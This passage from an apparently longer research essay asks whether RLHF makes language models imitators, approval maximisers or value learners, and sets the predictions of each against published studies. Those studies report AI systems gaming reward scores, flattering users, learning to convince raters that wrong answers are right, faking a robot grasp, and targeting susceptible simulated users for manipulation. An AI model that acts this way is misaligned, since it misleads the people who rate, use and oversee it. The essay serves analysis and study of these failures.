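The last stage is a form of imitation. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. Training minimises

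w₁ × KL(model, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(model, specialist 2) + …

where the weights w reflect each specialist's importance. Penalised RLHF also amounts to minimising a divergence of this form, with the optimal policy π* as the target. The final model is therefore an imitator, but it imitates specialists that training had already selected for high rewards, and it can inherit any tricks they learned for earning them.

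We can't tell from the report how much of the final behaviour came from people's preferences, because its description of the method omits the number of human annotations and the text of the rubrics. NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version, lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek's choices also don't prove what other companies do, and some may still rely on standard reward models for much of their training.

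Since a single model can combine several of these methods, the four questions apply to each source of reward separately.

| Variant | What are the data? | What does the score estimate? | How far ahead does it look? | How hard does training optimise it? | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | An AI judge's choices under fixed rules | The AI judge's verdict | One answer, plus whatever the rules anticipate | As in standard RLHF | Approval maximisation |
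| Rubrics | Marks on separate criteria | A weighted total of small verdicts | Usually one answer or report | As in standard RLHF | Approval maximisation; nearer to value learning if the criteria are learned |
| Reasoning reward models | People's choices or rankings | The rater's verdict, predicted with more thought | One answer | As in standard RLHF | Approval maximisation |
| Assisted raters | Verdicts reached with AI help | A better-informed verdict | As far as the assistants can trace the consequences | As in standard RLHF | Approval, closer to preferences on reflection |
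| REVOIR | What the user says in the conversation | How well an action serves each possible aim | One question or correction ahead | No training; picks the best of a few candidates | Narrow value learning |
| Training with simulated users | Conversations about a hidden goal | A judge's view of whether the goal was met, or the simulated user's approval | One turn or several | Reinforcement learning over a conversation | Value learning or approval, depending on who supplies the reward |
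| Outcome rewards | Test results or known answers | Nothing; it records whether the check passed | To the final result, possibly after hundreds of actions | Reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty | None of the three |

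## Which failures each category predicts, and which have been seen

If the categories matter in practice, systems in different categories should tend to fail in different ways. Testing this requires evidence from systems trained on people's judgements, or on a stand-in for them. Agents trained on outcome rewards don't qualify, because an agent that games a set of software tests is exploiting the tests rather than a model of anyone's preferences.

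### What each category predicts

An imitator should be about as capable as the people it copies and make their mistakes about as often as they do. If one reviewer in twenty raves about every short story, the imitator will rave 5% of the time. Further training should bring that rate closer to 5%, not past it.

For approval-direction, Christiano argued in *Approval directed agents* that a slightly botched system would "fail gracefully". He imagined that Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. Arthur, the agent, would then do careless work, but he would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Someone would soon notice, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a motive to hide the problem from the people who could correct it. Christiano thought approval-direction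 would sometimes also fail gracefully when Arthur predicted Hugh's ratings wrongly. If Arthur were smarter than Hugh expected, some of Arthur's intelligence would be wasted, which people could fix by trial and error.

An approval maximiser should respond differently to a careless rater. Suppose the shop's programmer reads only the summary of each patch. Arthur would write a good summary and a mediocre patch. A maximiser would try a huge number of patches and keep whatever she overrates, which might include a summary describing checks that nobody ran. We would expect flattery, persuasion and flaws hidden mostly where the rater doesn't look, all getting worse as training continues.

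A narrow value learner should behave well on requests like those it learned from, even where raters made mistakes, if it had the information to correct them. It should go wrong when it applies what it learned to unfamiliar kinds of requests. For example, it might learn from programmers at small shops that programmers want short patches, then write short patches for hospital software, where programmers want every input checked. These errors would not tend to please anyone in particular.

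Approval-direction and narrow value learning predict some of the same failures. A value learner with a slightly wrong reward will also find unhelpful answers that score well if it searches hard for high scores. A fall in quality under heavy optimisation is therefore a sign of maximisation, but it doesn't show whether the score represents approval or value.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

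Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising after its answers have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, whose comparisons would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

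Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes how quickly quality rises at first, and b how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Both values differ between methods and between reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Once a curve falls below zero, its formula predicts a policy worse than the one the developers began with.

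Suppose, for example, that a is 1 and b is 0.2. Best-of-n then raises the gold score most, by 1.25, with about 1,400 drafts. With 60,000 drafts, it raises the score by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Penalising that distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve the score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

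Optimizing an imperfect score does not always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to the true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is real improvement and half is noise, so quality still keeps rising. The gold score in their experiments eventually fell, so the reward model's errors must have been of some other kind. The reward model may, for instance, have been least reliable on the unusual answers that it scored highest.

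Later studies found much the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined repeated rounds of training, with a 7-billion-parameter model simulating the raters. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimisation, but the gains shrank with each round.

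More comparison data also improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach rose roughly as √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The trend persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

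These results are informative about the effects of optimisation pressure, but they provide little evidence about what the score means. The gold model's score was the definition of quality, so there was no difference between an answer it approved of and a good answer. All the damage therefore came from the smaller model's failure to predict the gold score.

The best-of-n results are more revealing because best-of-n works much like Arthur. It also overoptimised, and it peaked at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did. So choosing by predicted approval does not guarantee graceful failure, at least when the system considers thousands of options.

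### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to be the most obvious prediction of approval maximisation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in people's comparisons of answers. They used a language model to describe pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict from those features which answer people had preferred. It was correct for 71.3% of new pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

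People tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. The close result gives little reason to think the large model had learned much about people's deeper aims, although disagreement between raters limits how accurate any predictor can be.

Other analyses found a weaker preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three sets of comparisons, preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate rather than flattering.

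Even a slight bias in the comparisons can have a large effect on the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which in turn biases the policy. In the short-story example, training raised the share of raves from 5% to 42%. The paper proposes a change to training that prevents the policy from agreeing with users more often than before, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

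If this amplification were the main cause of sycophancy, we would expect sycophancy to increase greatly when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for this increase in three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The table gives the average score across the three families on each of three tests, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

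| Test | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the biggest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during a later stage that used outcome rewards, so a preference reward model did not cause it.

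These results favour imitation as an explanation for most of the sycophancy in these models. However, larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the demonstration data, so a small model that copies them may be imitating behaviour that those models learned by maximising approval. Yang and colleagues could not measure this influence. They did find a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and in all three model families the preferred answers produced it more strongly than the rejected ones. The comparisons therefore pushed the models towards sycophancy, though their behaviour often didn't become more sycophantic. The preference stages used DPO or a similar method, so the study does not show what prolonged optimisation against a separate reward model would have done.

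"Sycophancy" may also cover two behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families. Some prompts included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model deferred to such claims to some extent and already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Models seem to learn this from human text.

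By contrast, when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This tendency to give way had already appeared after training on demonstrations. Preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

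Yao and colleagues also explain why counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead. A user's claim changes the answer only if it outweighs the model's preference for its original answer. Later training made models much more confident in their answers, so they could switch answers less often while still giving the user's claim just as much weight. Sycophancy is therefore poor evidence for any one category unless researchers know which behaviour they are measuring and what was in the demonstrations.

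### Raters who are misled

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published a more direct test of approval maximisation, using human judges. They trained language models with a standard RLHF procedure on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Although the training was not intended to make the models mislead people, they became better at convincing people that their answers were correct without becoming more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on the questions and 18% on the programming problems.

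Imitation gives no reason to expect a model to become more convincing without also becoming more accurate. A value learner that modelled its raters' weaknesses would have discounted answers that merely sounded right, but one that treated every rater error as random would have favoured them, as an approval maximiser would.

More time would probably have helped the raters, but only to a degree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. Casper and colleagues regard carelessness as a problem that developers can address within RLHF, but they classify misleading answers as a fundamental limitation, because a reward model trained on approval leaves a gap between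 what is good and what people rate highly.

Raters sometimes cannot see enough to judge correctly. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions, but raters saw only flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the rater's viewpoint and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues analysed this kind of problem mathematically in a 2024 paper, which Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, discusses with Emmons. They assume that a policy maximises how good its behaviour looks to a person who may see only part of it. How good the behaviour looks can be broken down as

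apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

A policy that fully maximises apparent value must look at least as good as the best possible policy. If its true value is lower, people must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the policy corrects people's low opinion of its work at the expense of the work itself. Their main theorem is that a policy which is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of the two.

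Emmons illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Suppose honest cleaning is worth 8 to his parents, but they are watching television in the living room and see so little of it that they estimate it at 6. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is worth 5 but looks like 9, which is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip is overjustification. His parents now value his work correctly, but it is worth only 7 because it takes longer and interrupts the television. A child who learned only from his parents' approval would sweep the dirt under the couch, and if they started checking there, he would carry the broom through the living room instead.

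The definitions don't depend on what the agent knows or intends, so a policy can satisfy them by trial and error. Overjustification can be useful. Filan points out that someone worried about what an AI system is doing might gladly give up some performance to stay informed. An everyday example of overjustification might be a language model explaining at length how carefully it prepared an answer.

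The theorem describes a fully optimised policy, and no real policy is fully optimised. It also doesn't predict how large the errors will be. If raters can see nearly everything that matters, the policy has little to gain from either strategy.

### Training on users' own ratings

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Users who rate their own conversations have more at stake and are more likely to enjoy being told they are right.

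In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Additional safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

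Singling out the people on whom manipulation works is a particularly clear case of approval maximisation, because a model that copied average behaviour would not do it. The result also shows why a low overall rate of bad answers can be misleading. But the users were simulated, and the researchers made some of them susceptible, so the study shows that a model can learn to find such people, but not how common they are.

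OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One of several changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

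OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model.

If this diagnosis is correct, one source of reward had restrained the flattery that another encouraged. That would be hard to explain if all rewards based on human judgement encouraged flattery equally. But the diagnosis is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and several changes happened at once, so the user ratings may not have been the main cause. The failure came to light within days, as Christiano would have expected of a graceful failure. But he had careless work in mind, and this model was actively encouraging people's worse impulses.

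### Whether the label matters

One view is that the label matters a great deal, because Christiano expected only approval-direction proper to fail gracefully, and RLHF leaves out the approval of internal steps. A developer who called RLHF approval-directed might expect careless raters to produce a lazy assistant, and would be unprepared for one that had become better at convincing people of wrong answers. On this view, "approval maximisation" is the more useful name because it points developers to the second failure.

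Others would say that failures depend on what raters can see, how far ahead the system optimises and how strongly it is trained to maximise reward, regardless of its category. Best-of-n chooses much as Arthur does, but it overoptimises once it has enough drafts. The theorem about partial observation would also apply to Arthur if he maximised Hugh's rating and Hugh could see only part of what Arthur did. The refund example showed that the same reward model can be harmless when the system optimises over one turn but cause trouble when it optimises over ten.

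RLHF has even failed gracefully. The copied summaries in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues were dull but harmless, and the researchers could easily see what had gone wrong. This is close to what Christiano predicted for an apathetic Hugh, though nobody had approved the models' internal steps. The failure was probably mild because copying easily satisfied the raters and the relatively weak models had little ability to find anything worse.

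The second view has better evidence. Experiments that kept the same kind of system but changed the number of drafts, the amount of data or when people gave their ratings found large differences in how it failed. In the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, for example, far fewer customers had regrets when the training feedback came after the outcome. None of the studies discussed here ran the opposite experiment, which would keep the rater, horizon and optimisation pressure the same and compare RLHF with an agent whose internal steps also needed approval. Christiano's claim about approval-direction proper is therefore untested, which is a reason not to rely on it but not to reject it.

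The label "approval maximisation" can still be useful shorthand for the advice to look for errors that raters share and to be suspicious of rising scores. But a developer can't tell from the label whether a particular system has reached the point where those errors dominate.

### RLHF and imitation at equal usefulness

Some researchers conclude from the categories that developers should prefer imitation to RLHF because imitation is safer. In 2023, Christiano doubted this. He thought that if two models were equally useful, the one trained with RLHF would probably not be more dangerous. He called the question complicated and said he was uncertain, but he suspected that any difference was small and that settling the question would take experiments.

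The risks of imitation and of training with human feedback should be compared at equal usefulness. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred summaries from a model trained with human feedback to those from an imitator ten times its size. To match the smaller model, a developer relying on imitation would need a still larger network or much better demonstrations, and a larger network may have dangers of its own.

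One reader replied that a model which predicts ordinary text has a useful safety property, because it weights its outputs by how likely they are in the real world. RLHF changes those weights in ways nobody fully understands, and may make the model more inclined to imitate purposeful characters who want to preserve themselves. Another reader added that an ordinary predictor might describe a hostile agent but would still make unbiased predictions, whereas a model that RLHF had biased towards such an agent would itself be working against its users.

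Christiano answered that almost all the differences these critics described also appeared after supervised fine-tuning. He saw no important safety property that a model would lose by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text. A third reader noted that some of the worrying behaviour also occurred in large pretrained models without RLHF. A fourth doubted that other ways of making a useful assistant would avoid purposeful characters, since a model trained to imitate only its best-rated answers would probably imitate the same sort of character.

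Christiano accepted one version of the concern, which is that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly. In an extreme case, that includes outputs that drive people insane so that they give a good rating.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Yang et al. and Yao et al. found that much of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training, which fits Christiano's point about fine-tuning. Wen et al.'s experiment supports the concern that he accepted. None of these studies compares an imitator with an equally useful RLHF model, so Christiano's doubt remains reasonable but unproven.

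The table sets the predictions against the findings.

| Category | Prediction | What researchers found | Does it fit more than one category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Ability stays close to the demonstrator's | Not borne out for RLHF: raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time | No; it counts against pure imitation |
| Imitation | The system copies people's mistakes | Much sycophancy was present after pretraining and demonstrations | Yes: models trained for approval wrote some of the demonstrations |
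| Approval-direction | Careless raters get mediocre but harmless work | Summaries copied from the text when raters tolerated copying | Yes: also a weak approval maximiser |
| Approval maximisation | Scores rise while quality falls | Seen with reinforcement learning, best-of-n and DPO, using AI judges | Yes: also a value learner with a wrong reward, or approval-direction with too many options |
| Approval maximisation | Preference training increases flattery | Mixed: an increase in 4 of 9 comparisons, and a flattering GPT-4o after several changes at once | Yes: copying the preferred answers could also cause a small increase |
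| Approval maximisation | Persuasion improves without accuracy, and flaws stay hidden | People accepted more wrong answers after RLHF; the robot hand only appeared to grasp | Yes: also a value learner that treats raters' errors as random |
| Approval maximisation | The system manipulates people who reward it | Models targeted the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible | Mainly approval maximisation |
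| Narrow value learning | Sound behaviour in the domain, wrong inferences outside it | Reward models lost accuracy on comparisons from other datasets, as Le and colleagues found | Yes: also a predictor of one group's approval |
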